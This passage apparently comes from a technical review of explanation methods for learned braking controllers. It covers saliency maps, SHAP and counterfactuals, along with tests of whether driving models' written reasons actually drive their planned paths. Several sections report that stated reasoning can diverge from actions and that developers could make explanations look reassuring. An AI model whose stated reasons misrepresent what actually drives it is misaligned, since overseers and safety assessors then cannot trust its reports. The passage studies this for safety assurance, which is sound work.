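Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common way to make one. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first calculates how much the output, such as the detector's score for "vehicle", would rise if each number in the grid rose slightly. It averages these rates of change over the grid, which gives every filter one weight. In symbols, for an output y and the map Aₖ of filter k with Z cells,

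αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where the sum runs over all cells (i, j). Grad-CAM then multiplies each activation map by its weight, adds the maps together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the original image.

The map shows where in the image the evidence for "vehicle" lay. If the colour covers the stationary vehicle, that supports the claim that the detector responds to the vehicle. If it covers the shadow of a bridge, the shadow may explain a case of phantom braking. But the map doesn't show why the region mattered, such as its shape or contrast. It is also poorly suited to explaining missed vehicles, because setting negative totals to zero removes the regions that lowered the score, which might include the glare that hid the vehicle.

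The map is also limited by its coarse resolution. If a network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each cell is 32 pixels wide. Through a camera with a 50-degree field of view, a car 1.8 m wide and 20 m away would be about 22 pixels across, which is less than one cell, so the map could not separate the car from the shadow beneath it. Larger images make this easier at 20 m, but a fast car has to start braking at longer distances, where the problem returns.

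Most experience with saliency maps for learned controllers comes from video games. Hickling and colleagues describe a study that compared the maps with the eye movements of human players. The maps made it possible to separate failures where the program had focused on the wrong object from those where it had focused on the right one but chosen a bad action. In a braking function, an engineer could use that distinction to decide whether to examine detection or the decision. Another study they review concluded that Grad-CAM suits experts better than the general public, because reading the maps takes knowledge of how the networks work.

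### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. Suppose the car in the example starts emergency braking once the required deceleration reaches 5 m/s². It brakes because the required deceleration is 6.4 m/s². At the same speed of 16 m/s, it would not have braked if the gap had been larger than 16²/(2 × 5) = 25.6 m. With the gap still at 20 m, the speed would have to be below √(2 × 5 × 20) = 14.1 m/s to avoid braking.

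Such a counterfactual needs no baseline, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on the changed input. It is also easy to compare with a requirement. If a car at 16 m/s is required to start braking at least 28 m before a stationary vehicle, the counterfactual shows that this controller brakes too late.

However, one decision has many counterfactuals. A gap of 22.5 m combined with a speed of 15 m/s also brings the required deceleration to exactly 5 m/s², and so do countless other combinations. Most methods search for the smallest change, but metres and metres per second have no natural common scale, so someone has to decide whether 5.6 m of extra gap is a smaller change than a speed 1.9 m/s lower.

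For camera images, the change is an edit to the scene. Atakishiyev and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which removing a pedestrian from the picture changes a driving model's output from "stop" to "go". This identifies the pedestrian as the reason for stopping. In the running example, an engineer could paint out the stationary vehicle. If the model still outputs a braking command, something else in the image was enough to trigger it. The edit has to be realistic, since the model may otherwise react to traces of the editing. It also has to remove the vehicle's shadow and radar echo, which would be absent if the vehicle were. Structural causal models address this second requirement by specifying what else changes when one thing does.

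### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers train to imitate the controller. It is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read from top to bottom. *ReShap* (2026) describes a procedure for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Engineers run the trained controller for many episodes and record every state it reaches and the action it takes there. They calculate the SHAP values for each state, then fit decision trees and two kinds of regression equation to the full set of records. One tree covers every decision, so the explanation is global. But in *ReShap* a neural network first condenses each state into a short list of features, and the tree shows only how those features lead to an action, not how the network derives them from the raw input.

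For the 5 m/s² threshold, a tree fitted to city driving might consist of one rule: brake if the speed is above 14 m/s and the gap is below 23 m. That rule gives the right answer in the running example. But at 30 m/s with a gap of 80 m, the required deceleration is 900/160 = 5.6 m/s², so the controller brakes while the tree does not. The true boundary is the curve v² = 10d. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with one number, so the tree can only approximate the curve in steps. More steps make the tree more accurate but harder to read, and Hickling and colleagues note that a tree loses its interpretability once it becomes too complex.

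*ReShap* fits its tree to every state the controller visited, rather than a small selection, to keep the tree faithful to what the controller does. If the controller brakes hard in 1% of those states, a tree that never brakes hard can still agree with it 99% of the time. High overall agreement therefore means little unless engineers also report agreement in emergencies.

*Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (Wan, Li and Kusari, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that a tree trained on a controller's outputs may not reveal what the controller has learned. A tree could reproduce every braking decision it was trained on by testing the gap to the car in front, even if the network relied on that car's brake lights. The tree and the network would then make different decisions behind a car with broken brake lights.

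### Concepts and internal mechanisms

Some methods examine the calculations inside the network. Concept-based analysis tests whether the network uses something that a person can name, such as lit brake lights. Engineers collect one set of images with lit brake lights and another without, and record the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers it passes on, for each image. They find the direction of change in those numbers that best separates the two sets. Then they shift the activations slightly in that direction and measure the change in braking demand, which gives a number for the concept's effect. A saliency map shows which regions of an image mattered, and concept-based analysis helps explain what about a region mattered.

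Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) have a similar aim in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*. They argue that numerical attributions fail to capture the complex meaning of a road scene, and they propose a method that locates the important features and interprets them in terms people can understand. Testing for concepts in a prepared list is limited to the concepts someone has thought of. If nobody has collected images of low sun on a wet road, the analysis cannot show that the detector is sensitive to those conditions.

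Mechanistic analysis tries to reconstruct how the network calculates a braking demand, by finding which internal components carry the information that a vehicle is ahead and how later components use it. In a typical experiment, researchers run the network on an image of the stationary vehicle but replace one component's activations with those from an image of an empty road. If the braking demand disappears, that component was necessary for it. The resulting description of the network is partial, takes a lot of effort to produce, and may no longer apply once the manufacturer retrains the network.

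Wan and colleagues studied the attention weights in a network that controls throttle and steering on a simulated motorway. The network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to six neighbours. An attention layer gives each vehicle a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes the information about the vehicles in those proportions. The layer does this with more than one set of weights in parallel. In one set, the weights followed the positions of the neighbouring vehicles. In another, all the weight was on the vehicle directly ahead.

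That is desirable in a function that has to brake. But a weight measures how much of the information about a vehicle goes into the attention layer's output, and later layers could use that information to slow down or to speed up. Wan and colleagues mention that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything by themselves. The training reward fell to zero whenever the car went slower than a set minimum speed, so the network had little reason to learn to stop behind a stationary vehicle. It could give the vehicle ahead a large weight without having learned to stop for it.

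### Reasoning traces

Some driving models contain a language model and can generate a written reason for braking, for example "braking because a stationary vehicle is blocking the lane". Such a reasoning trace is the easiest explanation to read, but it may not be the actual reason the car braked. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can influence the braking command only if it comes before the command. Even then it may have no effect, and only a test can show whether it does.

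Other systems use a separate model to describe what the car is doing, without changing the driving model. Atakishiyev and colleagues tried this with Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about videos, on six driving clips of 4 to 12 seconds. It correctly answered straightforward questions about three clips from real roads. They asked harder or misleading questions about three simulated clips, and all three answers were wrong. In one clip the car was turning right, but they asked why it was turning left, and the model answered that it was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic. It also mentioned a red traffic light in a scene that had no traffic light. In the last clip the car drove through a red light, and the model's explanation was that the light was turning green.

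Six clips are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers picked the questions to expose weaknesses. A larger limitation is that Video-LLaVA was not driving and had no access to whatever was driving, so even its correct answers only described a scene and could not reveal why a controller had issued a command.

### Two applications to learned speed control

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) applied SHAP to a network they had trained to control a car's speed on a single-lane road with changing speed limits. The network receives seven inputs: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them, up to 150 m ahead. Its output is a number between −1, for the strongest deceleration available, and 1, for the strongest acceleration. During training,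 it received penalties for driving slower than the limit, using energy, changing acceleration abruptly and speeding. Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues (*LongiControl*, 2021) designed the simulation so that an ordinary notebook computer can train a controller in a fairly short time.

Liessner and colleagues break one decision down by input. At 270 m along the test route, shortly after the limit has risen to 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), the car is travelling at 21.7 m/s and the network outputs full acceleration. The baseline output is 0.08. The current limit adds 1.45, the car's own speed subtracts 0.78, and the previous acceleration adds 0.09. The other four inputs add about 0.16, which brings the total to 1.0. The high limit is therefore the main reason the car accelerates.

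They then repeat the calculation along the whole route and colour the graph of each input according to its share, red where it raises the output and blue where it lowers it. Around 300 m, the graph of the distance to a lower speed limit ahead turns blue, as expected of a driver who slows down in time. The previous acceleration acts as a kind of inertia, which they attribute to the penalty for abrupt changes. Such a diagram could expose a badly trained controller. For instance, Liessner and colleagues would take it as a strong sign of misbehaviour if a very high speed raised the output further.

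The evidence for the method is that the shares on one test route made sense to people who know about driving. That supports the plausibility of the explanation, meaning how right it looks to a person. The study tested no safety property. It did not report how often the controller exceeded the speed limit, and it could not have tested collision avoidance, because the road contains no other vehicles. The study suggests that randomly placed speed limits are equivalent to random traffic, but other vehicles can brake suddenly, and driving past a speed limit too fast does not by itself cause a crash. The baseline also came from the test drive, so on a route where the limit is 33.3 m/s throughout, the limit would match its baseline and receive a share of zero, even though the same network would be responding to it in the same way.

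A 2022 study by Cui and colleagues comes closer to braking because it includes a vehicle ahead. As Atakishiyev and colleagues describe it, the controller receives five variables: the distance to the vehicle ahead and the forward and sideways speeds of both vehicles. It then chooses whether to slow down, keep its current speed or speed up. The rewards encourage it to drive fast, keep a safe distance and avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. SHAP values, averaged for each action, showed that the distance and the two forward speeds had the most influence. The sideways speeds had little effect on any action. Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that the controller could do without them and that the simpler model might bring safety benefits.

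This result is useful to a developer who wants to know what the controller relies on, and it would have been worrying if distance had not mattered. But it is a weak reason to remove inputs. A vehicle that stays in its lane has almost no sideways speed, so that input hardly varies in ordinary following and its average share is bound to be small. Sideways speed matters when another car cuts in, which may be when the controller most needs to brake. Atakishiyev and colleagues report no collision rate, no smallest gap and no trial of the controller without the two inputs, so they give no evidence that removing those inputs is safe.

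## Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can look right, as the SHAP values for the learned speed controller did, and still be false. Suppose a braking network was trained in a simulator where pedestrians cross only at striped crossings, and its braking demand came to depend on the stripes instead of the people. An engineer shows it an image of a pedestrian on a crossing. The network commands braking, and a saliency map colours the pedestrian. The map looks right but is false, because the network gives the same command when the engineer paints the pedestrian out. A correct map would colour the stripes, although that would look like a mistake.

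The coloured pedestrian is a plausible explanation but not a faithful one, because it does not describe what the network computes. If the manufacturer used the map as evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians, the car could still hit someone crossing where there are no stripes. Anyone can judge plausibility by looking at the map. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that establishing faithfulness requires an intervention on the model, which means making a deliberate change and observing its effect.

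An explanation can also be true of a model other than the one being studied. In a study of a driving network, Priyadershi and colleagues appear to have calculated SHAP values for a second model, which they had fitted to predict how far the network's planned path shifts when the camera images are disturbed. The second model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in those shifts, so even a perfect explanation of it would reveal little about the network. They acknowledge that an explanation of a suitable type can still have the wrong content, and call checking the content the open problem for safety assurance.

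### Three experiments on an explanation

The most direct test is to remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. In the formula v²/(2d), resetting the speed from 16 m/s to its baseline of 10 m/s reduces the braking demand from 6.4 to 2.5 m/s², while resetting the gap from 20 m to its baseline of 50 m reduces it to 2.56 m/s². Speed therefore has a slightly larger effect than the gap, which matches SHAP's ranking, so SHAP passes the test. With an image, engineers blank out the pixels that the explanation highlights and check that the output falls further than when they blank out the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

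The result depends on what replaces the removed input. With the open-road baseline of 100 m and 20 m/s, resetting the speed to 20 m/s raises the demand to 10 m/s². In an image, the network may also react to the blanked-out patch itself.

The test also gives wrong results when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose a network brakes if it detects either the shape of the stationary vehicle or its lit brake lights. The network still brakes when only one of these is removed, so both look irrelevant unless they are removed together.

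A removal test can also correctly show that the network uses an input whose role people then misread. Suppose the camera's estimate of the gap contains an error that grows as the car's nose dips, and the network uses the dip angle to correct it. Removing the angle changes the braking demand, although the angle alone carries no information about whether a vehicle is ahead. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and the removal test all assign importance to suppressors. The explanation is faithful because the network uses the angle, but an assessor might wrongly conclude that the network treats a dipping nose as a sign of an obstacle.

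Adebayo and colleagues introduced a different check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and recalculated the map. A network with random weights cannot recognise a vehicle, so its map should change. Some methods' maps hardly changed, because those methods mostly traced the edges in the image. Grad-CAM passed the check. Failing is a good reason to reject a method, but passing proves little, because a method that coloured pixels according to an arbitrary function of the weights would also pass.

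Engineers can also repeat the explanation after a small change to the input, such as slight noise or the next camera frame. If the braking demand stays at 6.4 m/s² while the coloured region jumps from the stationary vehicle to the roadside, at least one of the two explanations is probably wrong. Stability does not show that an explanation is true, however, because a method that always coloured the middle of the image would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation should also change when a small change to the input changes the decision. For example, with a braking threshold of 5 m/s², a car at 16 m/s brakes at a gap of 25.5 m but not at 25.7 m.

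Each test can therefore expose some false explanations, but an explanation that passes all of them may still be false. A developer can also make a model's explanations look acceptable when its behaviour is not, so an assessor needs access to the model as well as the explanations.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different accounts of the same decision, even when each does its calculation correctly. Integrated gradients, another common attribution method, also starts from a baseline. Where SHAP switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, integrated gradients moves them all together in a straight line and adds up the effect of each along the way. For an input with actual value xᵢ and baseline value bᵢ, the share is

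(xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

For the braking formula, with the baseline of 50 m and 10 m/s, the results are:

| Method | Gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2.67 m/s² | 2.73 m/s² |
| Integrated gradients | 2.93 m/s² | 2.47 m/s² |
| Fall in demand when this input alone is reset | 3.84 m/s² | 3.90 m/s² |

SHAP ranks the speed first and integrated gradients ranks the gap first, though both sets of shares add up to 5.4. The removal test supports SHAP's ranking, but it is not a very neutral check because SHAP's calculation includes the same resetting step as the test. The two methods divide the joint effect of a short gap and a high speed differently, and the formula does not determine which division is right.

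*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared widely used explanation methods on the same models and data and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Many of the data scientists questioned for the study handled such disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as preferring a familiar method. This is a serious weakness for a safety case because a manufacturer could run several methods and submit the most reassuring result. Choosing the method before seeing the results would prevent that, but the chosen method could still be wrong.

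### What SHAP cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a limit that applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients. Three imaginary controllers illustrate the idea behind the proof. The car's speed is fixed at 16 m/s, the gap is the only input, and the baseline gap is 50 m.

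| Controller | Demand at 19 m | Demand at 20 m | Demand at 21 m | Demand at 50 m | Share of the gap at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking formula | 6.74 | 6.40 | 6.10 | 2.56 | 3.84 |
| Insensitive near 20 m | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 2.56 | 3.84 |
| Reversed near 20 m | 5.90 | 6.40 | 6.90 | 2.56 | 3.84 |

The third controller brakes less hard as the obstacle gets closer, which is dangerous, yet it has the same SHAP value as the correct formula. Because there is only one input, that input's SHAP value is the whole difference between the actual and baseline outputs, so it contains no information about how the controller brakes at 19 m.

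The theorem extends this to models with many inputs if the method, the data and the model meet certain conditions. The method must be complete, meaning that its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. The input must be able to vary around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the engineer is asking about. Finally, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

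Suppose the engineer applies some rule to the shares to decide whether a controller brakes harder or less hard as the gap shrinks from 20 m. The rule has a lowest success rate among controllers that brake harder, and another among controllers that brake less hard. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin reaches that limit, because it is right half the time in each case.

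This result is about guarantees, so SHAP may still give useful answers about a particular network. Training might favour smooth, simple models in which the shares reflect local behaviour. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They used each method to judge whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost all cases. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the actual input sometimes did much better on the tables. On images, every method was close to chance, although they treated each pixel as a separate input, which is a harder test than asking about a whole vehicle. None of the datasets concerned driving.

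The theorem does not rule out other methods. One is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with an input, which is reliable for very small changes. At a gap of 20 m, the gradient predicts that braking demand rises by 0.32 m/s² for each metre lost, and the true rise from 20 to 19 m is 0.34 m/s². From 20 to 10 m, it predicts a rise of 3.2 m/s², but the true rise is 6.4 m/s².

For larger changes, engineers can run the model repeatedly. Suppose they know that the braking demand cannot change by more than 1 m/s² per metre of gap, and they run the controller at every half metre from 20 to 25 m, which takes eleven runs. Every gap in that range is within 0.25 m of one they have tried, so the demand there differs by at most 0.25 m/s² from a value they have already computed. This answers the engineer's question directly, without any attribution. But the limit on how fast the demand can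 change needs its own justification, and the number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Eleven values for each of seven inputs make about 19 million combinations, which is one reason engineers turn to formal verification, where a mathematical proof replaces the separate runs.

Another option is to attribute the network's output to groups of inputs. According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), attribution to single inputs fails even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, but attribution to groups can succeed. The pixels in a braking network's images are highly correlated, so it makes more sense to measure the combined effect of all the pixels showing a stationary vehicle than the effect of each pixel separately.

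### Do stated reasons determine the action?

Researchers have mainly tested the faithfulness of reasoning traces on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images, write text about the scene and then output a planned path. Alpamayo, a family of VLA models from NVIDIA, writes one sentence and then plans the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. When the plan is to brake, the points get closer together along the path.

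*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested how often these sentences change when the images get worse. The study ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first with clean images and then under eight disturbances: darkening, brightening, light fog, heavy fog and four levels of random noise. It counted any altered word as a change. The stated reason changed in 16.9% of clips in light fog, 33.8% in heavy fog and 52.7% under the strongest noise. In one clip, a sentence about keeping distance to the vehicle directly ahead became an equally confident one about keeping the lane because no road user needed attention.

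Where the sentence changed, the planned path shifted by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m where it stayed the same. Each figure combines the shifts at all 64 points on the path. If every point moved equally, 21.8 m would mean a shift of 2.7 m per point, and 4.1 m would mean about half a metre. A changed path is not necessarily worse. The average distance between the planned path and the recorded drive was 2.00 m with clean images and rose by only 0.01 to 0.30 m, depending on the disturbance.

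The sentence and the path tend to change together, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both of NVIDIA, describe the link as a correlation. Fog may spoil the information that the sentence and the path both depend on, without either affecting the other. Chance may also contribute, because the model uses random numbers to choose its words. Although the researchers reset the random seed before each run, a sentence of a different length could leave different random numbers for planning the path.

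In another test, cutting the sentence off after one token (a word or part of one) raised the average error from 2.06 to 2.33 m. Writing the full sentence therefore seems to help the model plan, but this does not show that the sentence's meaning helps, because the model also loses computing steps when it writes less.

Researchers can separate these possibilities only by changing the sentence while keeping the images the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version. One edit deleted the text, and another changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any rewording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect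 of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they blanked out the camera images. The table gives the average shift per point of the path, and how often the path planned from the unedited text ended on the side, left or right, that the text stated.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Stated side reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
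| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few cases |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but rewriting the decision in the text changes the path less than deleting the text does. ORION needs some text, but reversing the text's meaning has no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5 responds most to the meaning of its text, but the largest effect is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

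The match for the Alpamayo models was no better than chance, but this may be partly an artefact of the measurement, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side from where the path ended. On a road that bends right, a path with a small nudge to the left within the lane still ends on the right.

They also removed objects from the images, such as a stopped truck that the model had given as its reason. The new text consistently left out the removed object, which is encouraging because it means the text depends on what is in the image. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. They give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurred.

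Nguyen and colleagues reached similar conclusions about braking in a driving simulator. ORION's text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did. They took a passage that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout another drive on an empty road. On average, this shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over the next three seconds by 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 m. The inserted text therefore influenced ORION's braking, but not through its meaning.

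The meaning of the inserted text did affect Alpamayo 1.5's driving. On an empty road, inserting a sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 m, and inserting an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the sentence about the car stayed in place throughout a drive, the vehicle had travelled 20 m less after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat these effects as upper limits because Alpamayo had not been trained on images from this simulator and may have relied on the text more than it would on a real road.

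Their results for a stopped car blocking the lane show how agreement between text and action can mislead. With the obstacle 10 to 20 m away, Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its action in 13% of cases and ORION's in 92%. Alpamayo had begun to slow early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking. An assessor who measured only agreement would have preferred ORION, whose text had no meaningful effect.

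How developers train a model seems to affect whether its stated reasons stay connected to its actions. Reinforcement learning often rewards a good result regardless of the reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and found that planned paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *RFEval* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also reduce faithfulness in general reasoning models, and *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found the same in models that combine images and text.

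Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse in Alpamayo, where the text had three to five times more effect in version 1.5 than in R1. They credit reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between text and action, but note that version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying language model and more training data, so the reward may not be the only cause.

A close link between a model's written reasoning and its actions is not always safer. If the model wrongly writes that the road is clear, the car should still brake for what the cameras show. A faithful reasoning trace is useful to an investigator, but it also means that mistakes in the text can affect braking.

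### Explanations with a measured error rate

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that safety engineering routinely uses imperfect instruments. A radar that sometimes misses a vehicle is still useful if engineers know how often this happens and design for it. By the same reasoning, an explanation method can be useful without being perfectly faithful, provided someone has measured how often its explanations are wrong.

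In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 sentences from Alpamayo 1.5 with the paths that accompanied them, and judged by hand whether each sentence fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Fifty failed, 43 of them because they included a claim that the images did not support, such as placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 52 sentences about following a vehicle, 40 passed, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The planned path carried out 74 of the 100 sentences that passed, so only about half of the 150 cases had both a sound explanation and a path that matched it.

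Paths that departed from the sentence were, however, more often unsafe. Among the 100 sound sentences, 7 of the 26 paths that departed from the sentence were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that followed it. A perfect detector of mismatches would therefore have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but would also have raised 19 false alarms. The automatic detectors Yu and colleagues built worked better when given the path relative to the lane and not just as raw points. The best caught most of the unsafe mismatches, but false alarms were common.

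With 2 unsafe paths in a sample of only 74, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. One person labelled most of the sentences. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

*Lost in Fog* provides error rates from a larger sample. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated a changed sentence as an alarm and a path shift above 5 m, on their combined scale, as the event it should detect. Over all eight disturbances, 83% of alarms were correct, but 35% of events raised no alarm. The alarm was least reliable under the strongest noise, where it sounded in 27% of the cases without an event, compared with 4% under the mildest noise.

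It also has two practical problems. It compares the disturbed image with a clean copy, which a moving car does not have. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds to process each frame on a data-centre processor, whereas the car in the running example has 1.25 seconds before impact. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing sentences from successive frames instead, but have not tested this. They do not claim that their alarm is ready for use in a vehicle.

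The comparison with radar therefore holds only if engineers measure the explanation method's error for its intended use. If they want saliency maps to show whether a detector relies on a vehicle or its shadow, they can take images where they know how removing each one affects the detector, and count how often the map highlights the right one. The images have to include late and difficult detections as well as ordinary following, which supplies most of the data. The error rate applies only to the model version they tested, so they have to measure it again after retraining.

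## Whether the model brakes for the right cause

A faithful explanation can describe a model that brakes for the wrong reason, such as the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. An engineer who has checked that an explanation is true of the model therefore still has to show that the model brakes for a valid reason.

### The brake lamp

Many driving models learn by imitation. Engineers record what a human driver saw and did, then train a network to predict the driver's action from the camera image. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong with a camera that films both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard lamp lights up whenever the driver presses the brake. The lamp and the braking coincide almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the lamp is on. A second network, trained on the same images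 with the dashboard masked, learns to brake for the pedestrian in the road. Both networks predict the recorded actions well, but only the second can drive, because the lamp stays off until somebody brakes.

A network with this fault can still score well on ordinary accuracy measures. Suppose a recording lasts 100 seconds, with ten images a second, and the driver brakes once for three seconds. If the lamp in each image shows the position of the pedal a tenth of a second earlier, a network that copies the lamp is wrong on only two of the 1,000 images, the one where braking starts and the one just after it ends. The network is 99.8% accurate, but it would never start to brake by itself.

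De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simulated tasks by showing the network the previous action of the expert it was imitating, for example as a number in the corner of a video game. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's moves but worse at playing. They also cite another group's experiment on the streets of a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove only 54% as far. It also collided 6.5 times on average, compared with 3.4 for the other network, although these counts varied widely.

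A feature attribution would show that the network relies on the lamp. If the network copies the lamp and the baseline is an unlit lamp, SHAP attributes the entire braking demand to the lamp and none to the pedestrian. The attribution alone does not reveal that this is a mistake; engineers recognise it because they already know that braking lights the lamp and not the reverse.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that the network's input shows the pedestrian as well as the lamp, so plain imitation would learn the right rule from unlimited data covering every situation. It attributes the problem to covariate shift, meaning that a car driving itself meets different situations from those in the recordings, and argues that researchers have confused this with causality. The disagreement affects the remedy more than the safety argument, because under either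 diagnosis a manufacturer needs to know what the network does when the hazard is present and the lamp is off.

### Cues that are partly legitimate

Most misleading cues are harder to recognise than a dashboard lamp. Engineers expect speed to receive a large share of the demand because the braking formula v²/(2d) depends on it. But a record of recent speeds also shows what the driver is already doing. If the car in the running example was travelling at 19.2 m/s half a second ago and is now at 16 m/s, it is already decelerating at 6.4 m/s², exactly the rate it needs to stop within 20 m. A network can output 6.4 m/s² by using the speed and the gap, or by continuing the current deceleration. SHAP could give the speed record a large share in both cases, but a network that only continues the current deceleration will not start to brake when a stationary vehicle comes into view.

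Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found that Alpamayo 1.5 depends heavily on the record of the car's own motion. They simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead and paired each with an otherwise identical scene without the obstacle. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples. The network had still registered the obstacle, since a simple classifier could tell the paired scenes apart almost perfectly from the network's internal activations. The researchers then removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing this record changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras.

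Cercola and colleagues also let the model drive in a simulator, replanning as it drove, in scenes where a vehicle ahead either drove on or stopped. In 24 of these scenes, only braking could prevent contact with the stopped vehicle. The model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the matching drives in which the vehicle drove on, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24. It was capable of braking harder. When they supplied the stopped vehicle's exact position and used it to push the planned path away, without retraining the model, there were no collisions.

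Finding the concept "vehicle ahead" inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it much in planning. To test that, an engineer has to change the obstacle, keep the speed record fixed, and measure whether the plan changes. The simulated images differ from Alpamayo's training images, which may exaggerate the failure. In recordings of real roads, the planned distance also followed the car's speed much more closely than the distance to the obstacle, although none of those scenes required braking.

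Alpamayo's written reasons had even less effect on its speed than the cameras. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of reasons that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly found that inserting contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration, into the same scene produced nearly identical planned paths as long as the model had either its cameras or its motion record. Manalu and colleagues measured some effect of the text in the same model, so the studies differ on whether the effect is small or absent.

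True and false causes of braking can both have a large influence on a model's plan, so ranking inputs by influence does not separate them. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner programmed to brake for roadside mailboxes as well as for vehicles and pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 1, mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 on the plan, vehicles 0.76 and pedestrians 0.74. Flagging every object with a large influence caught 92% of the false causes, but only 34% of the flagged objects were false causes.

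The remedy uses knowledge from outside the network to assign each object a plausibility between 0 and 1, depending mainly on whether the object is in the car's path or on course to collide with it. In its simplest form, the score is the object's influence multiplied by one minus its plausibility. With average values, a mailbox scores 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79 and a vehicle 0.76 × (1 − 0.78) = 0.17, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. With this score, 95% of the flagged objects were false causes.

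The test favours the method, since the researchers placed nearly all the false causes off the road, where their rule checks for them. The rule would also treat it as a mistake to slow down beside a parked van that might hide a pedestrian, because the van itself is not going to collide with the car. The rule takes the objects' positions from the planner's detections, so it cannot assess a vehicle the planner has missed.

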